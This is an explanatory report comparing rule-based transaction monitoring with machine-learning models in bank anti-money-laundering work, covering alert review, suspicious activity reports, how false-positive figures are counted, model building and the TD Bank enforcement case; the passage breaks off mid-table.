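# Machine learning compared with rule-based systems in anti-money-laundering investigation

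## How banks look for money laundering

Money laundering is disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate money. For example, a drug dealer might deposit street cash in a café's bank account and record it as coffee sales. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) note in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that, for a bank, practically any dealing with criminal money counts as laundering, whatever the customer intended and however simple the payment. The total amount laundered is unknown. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) puts the most quoted estimates at 2–5% of world output a year and cites United Nations research suggesting that authorities recover less than 1% of the proceeds of crime.

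National laws require banks to look for money laundering, and most of these laws follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. Banks must know who their customers are, monitor what they do, and report what looks suspicious. Most banks have long monitored customers using rules, which are conditions that people write in advance and that raise an alert whenever an account meets them. Many banks now supplement or replace these rules with machine-learning models, programs that learn from data how to score an account or a payment. Any comparison of rules and models depends on how banks organise the work and how mistakes are counted.

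### One account, from opening to report

This section uses the example of an invented café in Ohio whose owner opens a business account. The example follows the American procedure that FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes for bank examiners. FFIEC is the council through which US banking agencies agree on how to examine banks, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Details differ in other countries, though Redhead finds that most broadly meet FATF's minimum.

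The bank begins with customer due diligence. Staff check the owner's identity and, because the café is a company, identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FFIEC also expects the bank to understand the nature and purpose of the relationship well enough to create a customer risk profile and keep it current. The owner expects to deposit about $6,000 in cash a week. The bank records this and rates the café low risk.

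For some months nothing happens. Then the café deposits $3,000 in cash ten times over two weeks in March. US banks must generally report any cash deposit above $10,000, suspicious or not, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Customers who split their cash to stay under that limit are "structuring". To catch them, a bank might use a rule that raises an alert when a customer's cash transactions of about $3,000 each add up to $30,000 or more within 15 days. The café reaches $30,000 on day 14, which triggers an alert.

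The amounts and the window come from an FFIEC example, and each bank chooses its own. A poor choice can miss suspicious activity. FFIEC describes a bank whose structuring filter triggers only when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in one day, which misses the deposits just below that amount that structuring typically involves. A large bank runs many such rules, also called scenarios. The consulting firm EY (2018) surveyed banks, mostly about their European operations, and found that at least ten common scenarios were each in use at more than half of the banks. Alerts can also come from a teller who notices something odd or from a grand jury subpoena.

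A generalist reviewer looks at the café's alert first. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible outcomes: the reviewer finds a benign explanation, decides the activity needs continued monitoring, or escalates it into a case for deeper investigation. Much of the labour goes into this initial review. In EY's survey, 67% of investigators did it, and only 22% did the more detailed work that follows.

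If the reviewer escalates the case, an investigator goes through the account history and the due diligence file and searches news and public sources. Finding a food festival next door and a matching jump in card takings would close the case. Flat card takings and deposits at five different branches would add to the suspicion. The investigator doesn't have to prove a crime, or even name one with confidence, because FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement. The investigator must document a conclusion and send a recommendation to a person or committee with authority to decide.

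A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve laundering, that someone designed them to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that they have no apparent lawful purpose. A transaction that meets a rule's condition does not by itself require a report. According to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), regulators confirmed in October 2025 that a bank has to report suspected structuring only if it has that knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect. The same guidance now takes precedence over FFIEC's manual on some other points, including repeat reports and how to document a decision not to file. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can identify no suspect, counted from when a review finds the activity suspicious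 rather than from when the alert appears. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to look at the bank's process more than at individual decisions.

The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. The bank is not allowed to tell the café's owner about it. FinCEN counted 2.75 million reports from all kinds of financial institution for 2019, according to its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020). By fiscal year 2024 the count was 4.7 million, or about 12,870 a day, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

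After a bank files a report, it typically "hears nothing more", the American Bankers Association (ABA) complains. Redhead found that across countries, intelligence units and police give limited feedback on what a report was worth. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes how others instead judge reports when they are filed, on matters such as clear writing and correctly ticked boxes. Investigators do use the data, but the published figures don't show whether a particular report, such as the Ohio bank's about the café, was right. Over two years, more than 87% of the cases that the US tax authority's criminal investigators recommended for prosecution had a related Bank Secrecy Act filing, the ABA Banking Journal reported, though these filings include routine cash reports as well as suspicious activity reports. FinCEN also advertises a "90 percent" effectiveness figure, which the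 Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank hostile to the system, traced to a survey in which 90% of law enforcement officials said they value the data.

### Rules and models

People write the conditions in a rule-based system. A bank can apply one set of rules to all retail customers and a finer set to those with direct deposits, and it can compare each account with that account's own profile. But someone has to choose every threshold, and according to McKinsey's *The fight against money laundering*, banks base these choices mostly on industry red flags, basic statistics and expert judgment.

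To build a machine learning model, developers usually start with past accounts, each with a suspicion label that records whether an investigator reported it. The label is an imperfect proxy for whether anyone laundered money. A program then works out which combinations of many kinds of data were associated with a report, and the resulting model gives each account a score. In the notation of Jensen and Iosifidis, this score is F(x), the estimated probability that an account with features x should be reported, and the system raises an alert when F(x) ≥ ε, where ε is a threshold the bank sets.

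A bank can use a model in one of three ways, and vendors often don't say which one their claims refer to. The model can rate customers' risk, so that a learned score determines whether the café starts as low or high risk. It can raise alerts itself, either replacing the $30,000 rule or running beside it. Or it can be a triage model, which scores the alerts the rules have already raised so that reviewers see the most likely ones first, or never see the least likely. A triage model can save reviewers a lot of time, but if the café's deposits don't trigger a rule, it never scores them.

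### Counting the mistakes

The rest of this report uses three measures. Recall is the share of truly suspicious cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. The false-alert share is the share of alerts that investigators close as unfounded. People call both of the last two the "false positive rate", although they can differ by a factor of thirty or more.

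In an invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which are used to launder money. Its system flags 90% of those accounts and 3% of the innocent ones. Its investigators close every alert on an innocent account and report all the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 29,970 | 969,030 | 999,000 |
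| All accounts | 30,870 | 969,130 | 1,000,000 |

The system flagged 29,970 of the 999,000 innocent accounts, which is 3%. Those same accounts made up 97% of the day's 30,870 alerts. The system therefore left 97% of innocent customers alone, even though 97% of its alerts were false.

The false-alert share is high mainly because launderers are rare. There are 999 innocent accounts for every guilty one, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. To reduce the false-alert share to 50% at the same recall, the bank would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, one thirty-third of its current rate. If 10,000 of the accounts were laundering instead, the same system would have a false-alert share of 77%. Two banks can therefore run identical systems and report very different false-alert shares.

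A bank can also lower its share of false alerts by missing more launderers. Suppose it raises the threshold until the system flags only 500 launderers and 2,000 innocent accounts. The false-alert share drops from 97% to 80%, but recall falls from 90% to 50% and another 400 launderers go unflagged. In practice the bank would see only the first change. It can count its alerts and track how investigators handled them, and it can estimate the false positive rate fairly well because nearly all its accounts are innocent. To measure recall, it would also need to know how many launderers went unflagged.

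### Where "over 90% false positives" comes from

Writers on transaction monitoring often claim that 90% or 95% of alerts are false positives. They nearly always mean the false-alert share.

Estimates of the share of alerts that are false positives can be traced mostly to consultants. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, gives an average of 90–95%. Keith Furst gives the same range in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a 2017 guest post on a software vendor's blog, and credits the accounting firm PwC. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* gives 95%, citing a legal trade journal. A footnote in McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives "more than 90 percent" without a source. Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98% of alarms can be false, citing another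 McKinsey article. None of these passages gives the number of banks behind its figure or defines "false". Redhead, who interviewed 63 specialists, gives a wider range of roughly 70–95% and warns that performance data are difficult to collate.

The best actual count is in *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group of large US banks that wanted the reporting regime reformed. Nineteen member banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. That suggests about 96% of alerts were false. The two totals are not fully comparable, though. FinCEN noted that the alert count covered only money-laundering alerts while the reports included fraud, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. Several alerts can also feed a single report, which makes it look less accurate.

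The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as false. According to FinCEN, banks in the same study filed reports on an average of 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases. FinCEN counted only the alerts that never became cases as false positives. If 4% of alerts end in a report and 42% of cases do, then roughly 9.5% of alerts become cases, though this estimate is rough because the 42% comes from only 13 of the banks. The false-positive rate is therefore about 90% if it includes only alerts that reviewers dismissed before they became cases, and about 96% if it includes every alert that didn't lead to a report. That choice alone could explain much of the spread in the folklore figure.

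Other data mostly agree on the order of magnitude, with large differences between businesses. In EY's survey, 14% of retail banking alerts ended in a report, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets. Jensen and Iosifidis describe several sets of real alerts that banks gave researchers. A US institution reported 34 of 6,113 alerts, a Norwegian bank reported 750 of about 16,900 flagged transactions, and about 3% of 500,000 alerts from an unnamed bank were truly suspicious. Researchers may not have received every alert, but the selection would have to be heavy for the true share to be above half.

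The claim holds for broad rule-based monitoring at large banks, at least in the late 2010s, when most of the counting was done, but it does not apply to all rules. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Singaporean bank OCBC, whose old rules looked for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. A typical rule of this kind fires when a customer makes more than N transactions to new payees within T days. Reviewers confirmed 61% of the alerts, so 39% were false. The rules had a narrow target and produced only 211 alerts a month, and Zhang and colleagues warn that tightening such rules lets the more sophisticated mules through. The 39% figure does not show how many mules the old rules missed.

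## The case for models that read more kinds of data

A narrow rule can give a bank accurate alerts, as OCBC's did, and still miss every mule whose account falls just outside its condition. Advocates of machine learning think rules in general have this weakness. In their view, launderers are usually exposed by a combination of individually unremarkable facts, such as the age of an account, who pays into it and how fast the money leaves. A model can weigh those facts together, unlike a rule with one or two fixed thresholds.

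Most people who argue for models that read more kinds of data work for banks or for companies that sell to banks. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that a system the bank developed with Google found two to four times more financial crime, with 60% fewer false positives. HSBC piloted the system in 2021. According to *HSBC*, a case study by the consulting firm Celent, the bank then moved to make it the primary monitoring system, so the model raises alerts itself instead of filtering those that rules raise. Google sells AML AI, the product at the system's core, to other banks.

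The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, has made one of the fullest cases for monitoring that uses more kinds of data. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024), the group complains that banks keep running scenarios that almost never find anything useful, because supervisors expect them to cover every red flag. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), it calls the old approach a "drag net" that led banks to file low-quality reports. It wants monitoring to cover customers' behaviour and attributes as well as their payments, partly because the extra information can also clear people by explaining a payment that looked odd on its own.

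Some officials agree. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), which India's central bank set up, says that static rules work slowly and miss many mule accounts, and it has built a model for banks to use instead. The Dutch central bank accepts that models help banks detect complex transactions, according to *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper in which the Dutch Banking Association sets out the banks' own case.

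Advocates also argue that criminals learn the rules. Rouhollahi (2021), in *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection*, writes that launderers soon find out which patterns banks look for and switch to others. Structuring is the obvious example, since launderers do it only to avoid the $10,000 cash report.

### What each kind of data can show

Rules already make heavy use of payment history. According to Rouhollahi, they typically check for amounts above a threshold, transfers to blacklisted countries and repeated payments to one account. Models use the same records in many more ways. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked for the Portuguese software supplier Feedzai, took the amounts each account sent and received and computed about 400 totals, averages, extremes and counts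 over periods from one day to two months. They kept the most useful 100 or so. Some of these compare a short period with a long one, which makes a sudden burst of activity stand out from the account's own past. A rule could make any one of these comparisons, but someone would have to set a threshold for each.

Totals also lose the order of payments. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) tries to preserve it by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on the raw sequence of payments.

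A bank can use the customer record to judge what activity to expect. A $40,000 payment may be normal for a property developer but unusual for a student. Rules can use the record by giving each group of customers its own thresholds. The Wolfsberg Group objects that these groups rely on what customers said when they opened their accounts, and it would rather regroup customers continually by what they do. A model can take occupation, age, country and length of relationship as inputs alongside the payments. Outsiders can't easily check how much these inputs help, because the usual public test sets label transactions and contain no customer profiles, as *JevRisk* (2026) points out.

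Some banks have almost no customer data to use. For *Machine learning methods in Anti-Money Laundering*, Malkovski (2025) worked with LHV Bank, which processes payments for more than 200 other financial institutions. When a shopper buys a laptop from a retailer that uses such a bank, the bank gets the details of that purchase but no other information about the shopper.

Links between counterparties can expose a group whose members each look harmless. According to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026), money mules rarely work alone, and the accounts in a recruited network tend to share counterparties, addresses and postal codes. A rule can count how many people an account deals with, as OCBC's old rules did, or check whether a counterparty is on a list. Rules can also set conditions on the counterparties of an account's counterparties, but these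 quickly get unwieldy, and it's difficult to guess sensible thresholds for them. OCBC's model has 47 inputs about networks, including how many connected customers the bank has already reported.

Device and login records can connect accounts that never pay one another. If one person runs five accounts from the same phone, payment records may not show it. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a similar pattern in card fraud, where rings use one device with many cards in short bursts while each payment looks ordinary. A rule could easily count accounts per device if the bank feeds its login records into the monitoring system.

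Rules can also make limited use of payment text. Rouhollahi mentions rules that search transfer messages for particular words, such as names connected with terrorism. A word search can't assess whether "invoice 114" makes sense on a teenager's account, but a text classifier can, and its result can be added to the model's inputs. The Dutch Banking Association says banks mostly use language processing in this supporting role. Models can also draw on documents. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study by Badal-Valero and colleagues of the leading digits in the financial statements of 335 suppliers to a company on trial for laundering. Genuine accounts tend to contain many more figures beginning with 1 than with 9, and invented ones often don't. The evaluation seems to have used partly simulated data, so the study illustrates the method but is weaker evidence of its benefit.

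News and company registers give the bank information about what happens outside it. The Wolfsberg Group's list includes company structures, ultimate owners, watch lists and verified social media accounts. Rules handle this information well when a single fact is enough, as when an owner's name matches a sanctions list. They are less suited to a newspaper story about a customer's former business partner, because alerting on every such story would overwhelm the reviewers and ignoring them all would waste the information. In a model, the story can raise the score slightly, so that it matters only if other signs also suggest money laundering.

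Data from other banks can also help. A mule network usually runs through several banks, each of which has records of only part of it. Ahmad and Deodhar report that a government registry in India has circulated more than two million suspected mule accounts to participating institutions. A rule can check payments against such a list as easily as a model can. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* proposes that each bank turn a device's details into a scrambled code and share only the codes and the number of confirmed frauds tied to each. In a simulation that split one dataset among several institutions, the shared counts helped as much as if one institution had held everyone's history. Whether banks could legally share laundering suspicions this way varies by country.

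### How much of the data is new

Only some of this data is new to the bank. News, registers and other banks' records come from outside. The bank usually has device logs already, though often not in its monitoring system. It also has payment history, payment text, customer records and most of the links between counterparties, since those links come from the payments themselves. Eddin and colleagues built all their network features from transfers the bank already held.

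Google's AML AI, a well-known commercial system, can run on the kinds of data banks have long used. According to Google Cloud's *AML AI overview*, the product uses only data the bank supplies. Google Cloud's *AML input data model* requires tables of customers, account holders, transactions and past investigations. Banks may add up to 100 further indicators per customer, but Google advises them to start with none. The format also includes login events and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, but Google marks both as experimental, meaning that no production version uses them.

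Other systems also rely mostly on payment data. OCBC's model has more than 280 inputs, and 263 of them at least partly describe payments. Only 16 are in the group covering devices, sessions and channels, and the examples Zhang and colleagues give from that group are counts of the channels a customer used, which a bank can get from its payment records. Ahmad and Deodhar dropped the IP address field from their Indian data because it was blank for 66% of transactions and its values almost never repeated in the rest.

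A bank could buy a machine learning model and run it on the data it already uses, or collect device signals and write rules about them. The two choices are separate, though advocates often present the model and the extra data as one package.

### How a bank builds a model

A bank has to decide what to score. Jensen and Iosifidis point out that it can be difficult to tell whether one payment, taken alone, is laundering, so developers often score accounts or customers instead. Eddin and colleagues scored each account every day, while Google Cloud's *Understand prediction outputs* describes one score per customer for each complete calendar month. The timing limits how a bank can use the scores. Malkovski separates monitoring that checks a payment as it happens, and can stop it, from monitoring that checks batches of payments afterwards. A monthly score can lead to a report, but it comes too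 late to stop money that left within the hour.

Developers then compute features, the numbers the model uses to calculate its score. The Dutch Banking Association advises them to ask investigators what they look at in a case, and to include signs of low risk, such as payments to government agencies, as well as signs of high risk. Each feature must describe the account as it was before anyone suspected it. Ahmad and Deodhar therefore deleted the columns that recorded account freezes, and cut off each mule's history one day before the investigation ended. Otherwise, a model could learn that frozen accounts tend to belong to mules, which doesn't help find mules that nobody suspects yet.

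For supervised learning, the bank also needs labels. Google's product trains on suspicious activity reports and on customers the bank decided to drop. OCBC used police seizure orders and its own analysts' findings, which gave it 1,680 mules and 496 customers analysts had cleared. Mules made up 77% of these labelled customers, far more than their share of all the bank's customers, so Zhang and colleagues added unlabelled customers, whom they treated as innocent, until there were five innocent examples for each mule. If any of the added customers were undetected mules, the model was trained to classify them as normal.

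OCBC's model consists of boosted decision trees, a common choice for tables of this sort. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions: is the account under 30 days old, and if so, has it received money from more than ten people? Each path through the questions ends in a number. Training begins with the same score for every account. The program builds a small tree that corrects some of the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the scores, works out the remaining errors, and builds another tree to reduce those. In symbols:

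new score = old score + η × output of the new tree

Here η is a small number that stops any one tree from dominating. OCBC set it at 0.03 and limited each tree to at most eight questions in a row. The formula 1/(1 + e^−S) then turns the total S into a score between 0 and 1. Each path through a tree is much like a rule with up to eight conditions, except that the program chose the conditions and thresholds, and the final score combines many such paths.

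Supervised learning depends on the quality of past cases, so banks also look for anomalies without using labels. Clustering, one such method, groups customers with similar behaviour. Jensen and Iosifidis describe how Alexandre and Balsa divided about 2.4 million clients of a financial institution into seven clusters and judged two of them risky, including one whose clients made many small transactions. Alexandre and Balsa then trained decision trees to find simple rules that reproduced the clusters, presumably because bank staff find rules easier to work with.

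Another method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each customer's data into a few numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. The network learns to do this well for ordinary customers, so a large rebuilding error marks an unusual one. In another study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, Paula and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress the data on each of 819,990 Brazilian exporters to three numbers, and identified 20 firms as high-risk from their rebuilding errors. The main attraction of anomaly detection is that it might find a scheme nobody has labelled yet. But many unusual customers are innocent, and the Dutch Banking Association warns that these methods generally produce more false positives than supervised ones.

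To add network data, Eddin and colleagues represented accounts as points and payments as arrows between them, and updated the network daily. They counted each account's counterparties and how many counterparties those had in turn. They also ran 50 random walks from each account, following payments until a walk reached an account already known to be suspicious or had no more payments to follow. They used the share of walks that reached a suspicious account and the lengths of the walks as features. Both the counterparty counts and the walk features improved the model. In a real bank, though, investigations take time, so the most recent accounts don't yet have the labels that the walks rely on. When the team used a preliminary model's predictions in place of the missing labels, the walk features added nothing beyond the counterparty counts.

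Ahmad and Deodhar went further and trained the model to learn the network features itself. They treated every row in the bank's database as a point and linked two rows when one referred to the other, so two accounts with the same address were two steps apart. Their graph neural network combined information from rows up to three steps from each account.

Finally, the bank sets the cut-off, ε in the earlier notation. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but its analysts can investigate only about 100. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8, which gave the best balance in testing between accurate alerts and missed mules and left a queue the analysts could handle. Where necessary, they adjusted the scores so that about 80% of customers scoring 0.8 were mules. Google, by contrast, warns banks not to read its scores as probabilities. A bank can also build a separate small model for each type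 of laundering and set a lower cut-off for the types it is most concerned about. The Dutch Banking Association notes that separate models have trouble with schemes that combine several types.

### Fourteen payments of $900

In another invented case, someone opens an account, and three weeks later it receives 14 transfers of $900, $12,600 in all, from people who have never paid it before. Within the hour, the whole sum goes to one account at another bank. The owner logs in from a phone that four other customers of the bank also use.

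Common threshold rules raise no alert. The $10,000 report covers cash, and these are transfers. The rule that caught the café in Ohio also counts only cash, and its threshold is a $30,000 total. No single incoming payment is large, no listed country is involved, and the messages say "thanks" or "rent". A rule that compares the account with its own past has only three weeks of history to use, with almost no activity in it. A rule like OCBC's, which counts transactions to new payees, counts only one.

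A model can combine the signals. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a mule, and that past cases gave the bank these (made-up) frequencies:

| Signal | Mule accounts with it | Innocent accounts with it | Ratio | Chance of a mule, given only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in the past 30 days | 20% | 4% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Ten or more first-time payers in a week | 30% | 3% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Nearly all incoming money gone within an hour | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.8% |
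| Device shared with three or more other accounts | 20% | 1% | 20 | 2.0% |

An alert based on any one of these signals would be wrong at least 98% of the time. If the signals are independent, however, their ratios multiply to 5 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 8,000. The odds that the account is a mule then rise from 1:999 to about 8:1, a probability of 89%, above OCBC's cut-off of 0.8. Without the device data, the probability would be only about 29%.

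Real signals are not independent. Everyone who pays a brand-new account is a first-time payer, so the top two rows of the table partly count the same evidence twice, and 89% is too high. Boosted trees handle this better than multiplication because they can learn from accounts that had both signals.

The account's activity could also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps 14 friends are renting a villa, and the organiser, who shares a family tablet with four relatives, has just paid the owner. If the bank knows that the receiving account belongs to a holiday company that hundreds of its customers pay every summer, the model can lower the score. The Wolfsberg Group has this sort of clearing in mind.

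### Would a better rule catch it?

Once the pattern is known, a bank could catch this account with a better rule. The rule would alert if an account is under 30 days old, has ten or more first-time payers in a week, sends nearly all the money on within an hour and shares a device with at least three others. With the frequencies in the table, and still assuming independence, it would flag about five mules and one innocent customer in a bank with a million accounts. Most of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss about 995 of the bank's 1,000 mules. A model with only these four signals and a cut-off of 0.8 would flag exactly the same accounts, so it would be no improvement on the rule.

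If the bank loosened the rule to require any three of the four signals, it would catch about 62 mules, with 105 false alerts. A model with its cut-off lowered to 30% would catch 42 mules with 46 false alerts, because it gives the shared device more weight and so skips accounts that show only the other three signals. If the mule waits until the next morning to move the money, the strict rule raises no alert, but the model still gives the account 39%. These advantages are modest, and a person could get most of them by adding up points assigned to each signal. Under the definitions used here, such a scorecard is still a set of rules.

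The advocates' case therefore depends on scale. Four signals can form 11 combinations of two or more, which a careful analyst could work through in a day. OCBC's 280 inputs form more than 39,000 pairs, before counting larger combinations or choosing thresholds. Nobody will write all those rules or know beforehand which are worth writing. A training program can search through the combinations, and can search again when money mules change their habits.

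The invented account is also one of the easier kinds to find. People who open accounts on purpose to move criminal money tend to follow recognisable patterns, which rules and models can largely manage, according to *Not All Mules Are Born Equal*, a supplier's article from LexisNexis Risk Solutions. In Ahmad and Deodhar's data, the median mule account had 1,196 transactions before the cut-off date. Some of the owners had answered a job advertisement or done a favour for someone they trusted, and a few never learned what their account was used for. In accounts like these, the criminal payments are mixed in with years of normal ones, so it is much harder to say in advance what a rule should look for.

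Most of the advocates would keep some rules. The Dutch Banking Association thinks rules can be enough for simple risks such as basic structuring, if the bank tests that they work. It recommends models for complex schemes such as carousel fraud, in which traders pass goods across borders to reclaim sales tax that nobody paid. The Wolfsberg Group criticizes the drag net but still recommends rules for well-defined risks, combined with supervised models where good past cases exist and anomaly detection for schemes nobody has yet described.

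## The case for keeping rules, alone or with a model behind them

According to *JevRisk*, most banks in late 2026 still monitor payments with rules and review the alerts by hand. Habit and old software explain part of this, but rules also have advantages that advocates of models tend to give little attention. Some of these advantages matter most where models are weakest.

### What rules do well

Staff know in advance what will trigger a rule's alert. When the café in Ohio reached $30,000 in cash on day 14, the reviewer knew which condition it had met, and an examiner who opens the file three years later will know too. The Wolfsberg Group, which wants banks to move on from rules, grants that the cause of such an alert is clear to the analyst, though "blunt". Eddin and colleagues write that auditors often require explainable alerts, which is one reason they kept the bank's rules running and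 put their model behind them.

Rules also treat the same facts the same way, as does a trained model until it is retrained. But models deteriorate, so banks have to retrain them, and afterwards the same 14 payments might score 0.78 instead of 0.81 although nobody decided they were less suspicious. A rule's threshold changes only when a person changes it, and there should be a memo recording the change.

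Analysts can turn a published laundering pattern into a rule as soon as they read about it. In 2014 FinCEN warned banks about funnel accounts. Its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), against TD Bank, again describes them as accounts that receive several cash deposits in one area, often below the reporting threshold, with the money soon withdrawn in another. An analyst could write a rule for this in an afternoon, such as one that flags three cash deposits under $10,000 followed within three days by withdrawals from cash machines abroad. The numbers would be guesses, and testing them would take longer, but the bank would have some coverage. A model trained on past reports would probably learn the pattern only after investigators had found and reported enough funnel accounts. Simple rules also fall outside US supervisors' guidance on models.

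New products raise the same problem because they have no past cases. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) lists patterns that worry investigators of phone-based payments in Africa, such as a dormant wallet that suddenly handles unusual sums, or repeated cash-ins just under the limit for customers whose identity the provider has checked less thoroughly. Each pattern could run as a rule from the day a service launches. The paper uses them as inputs to a model and keeps the old rule signal only as a reference point for audits. It therefore supports starting with rules more than staying with them.

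Supervised models also depend on suspicion labels. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a generator of artificial payment data, reports that these labels remain imperfect because banks rarely learn of convictions promptly. A rule can run without labels, although the bank still needs some to check how well the rule works.

### Where rules are weak

Launderers can learn a threshold and stay under it, as structuring below the public $10,000 limit shows. A bank's own thresholds are not public, but a patient launderer could estimate them by sending different amounts through several accounts and noting which accounts the bank closes. This is harder with a model, whose cut-off applies to a combination of many factors.

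Rules also handle context badly. Zhang and colleagues observe that a rule combining several conditions is brittle, and the strict rule in the earlier mule example missed nearly every mule. Setting separate thresholds for each customer group helps, but forty rules across ten groups means maintaining 400 thresholds.

Rules are criticized as slow to update, although anyone can write one in an afternoon. The delay comes from coding, testing and approval, which models go through too. The Wolfsberg Group complains that banks keep reopening old decisions about simple rules, and that overlapping reviews stretch the launch of a new model from weeks to months. It's therefore hard to tell from the outside whether a bank's monitoring is out of date because it uses rules or because nobody maintains them. In one recent case, the two causes can be told apart.

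### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, among other charges. The bank and its US parent company agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank admits everything in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* but neither admits nor denies the additional findings in FinCEN's order.

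Some of TD's rules were poor at detecting suspicious activity. TD launched the phone payment service Zelle in April 2017, and in August 2020 it added Zelle to two rules written for wire transfers. The rules raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped a customer's personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer had to use more than 90% of that limit within five days to set off either rule. The Department of Justice concluded that the rules covered activity that "effectively could not occur". Customers moved more than $75 billion through Zelle, almost all of it unmonitored. TD also applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a one-person business, and it had no rule that compared customers with their own past behaviour.

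From about 2011, the bank did not apply its monitoring rules to domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries American wages and bills, or to most cheques and transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, this left 92% of transactions unmonitored, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Some of them were low-risk. Staff had proposed a rule for ACH payments in 2012, but an executive rejected it. FinCEN found that the monitoring system lacked the transaction codes it needed to identify 98% of these payments.

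The bank also added no new rules from at least 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine, according to the Department of Justice. FinCEN dates a dozen additions to 2013–2015, so the period without new rules may have started slightly later. In 2011 managers took several rules on large business cash deposits offline to recalibrate them, and did not restore them until late 2022. By FinCEN's account, the bank missed more than 150 alerts on one group of supposed precious-metals dealers as a result. TD had also shelved its two funnel-account rules in 2013, a year before the FinCEN advisory, because of problems with the data, and never restored them. When staff proposed updating the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives.

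### What a model would have cured

A model that used each company's size and history could have fixed the problem of uniform thresholds. FinCEN describes a heating and air-conditioning company that reported annual revenue of at most $500,000 and then put more than $3.5 million through its accounts in nine months, partly in over 1,000 person-to-person payments. A model might well have flagged that mismatch, and a rule comparing turnover with declared revenue might have too. Either would have needed data on the payments, many of which TD did not monitor.

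A model would have solved only part of the Zelle problem at best. It could have learned smaller thresholds, but the bank had no separate code for Zelle payments until 2020, and because its rules almost never flagged Zelle users, its past reports would have contained few examples to learn from. The fault in the rule was also easy to find by comparing the alert threshold with the payment cap, and one employee complained that Zelle activity got lost among the much larger wires. To find the same fault in a model, someone would have had to run Zelle-sized payments through it and study the scores.

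A model would not have helped with the trillions of dollars in transactions that TD left unmonitored, because a model scores only the data a bank gives it. It also would not have reliably corrected bad data. In June 2023 about 7% of TD's outgoing international wires wrongly listed the United States as their destination, and a model would have used the same field. TD's rules were also frozen, but managers who called new rules "regrettable spend" would probably not have paid to retrain a model. Extra alerts would have needed reviewers, and in 2018 the bank already had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts.

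Some of the worst activity was obvious to staff without a detection system. Da Ying Sze, whose network moved about $474 million through TD, sometimes deposited millions of dollars in cash in a day and bribed branch staff with gift cards. A store manager emailed a colleague, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Monthly reports also listed companies in Sze's network as outliers, but the official who received them didn't read them carefully.

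The TD Bank case is therefore weak evidence against rules. It does show that rules can go out of date unnoticed when someone has to request a budget for each change. Scheduled retraining of a model would avoid some of those requests, but a bank would still have to pay for the retraining and for people to review the results.

### Three mixed designs

A bank can keep its rules as a minimum and add alerts from a model, or it can use a triage model to rank the rules' alerts or drop the least suspicious ones. According to *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, triage came first, and models replaced the rules only later, in some mature systems.

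Suppose the invented bank from earlier used rules to flag 900 of its 1,000 launderers and 29,970 innocent customers. Suppose also that an added model would find 40 of the launderers the rules missed but raise 2,000 more false alerts. Finally, suppose a triage model could drop 80% of the false alerts while keeping 90% of the true ones, roughly what Eddin and colleagues measured.

| Design | Alerts to review | Launderers flagged | Launderers missed |
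|---|---|---|---|
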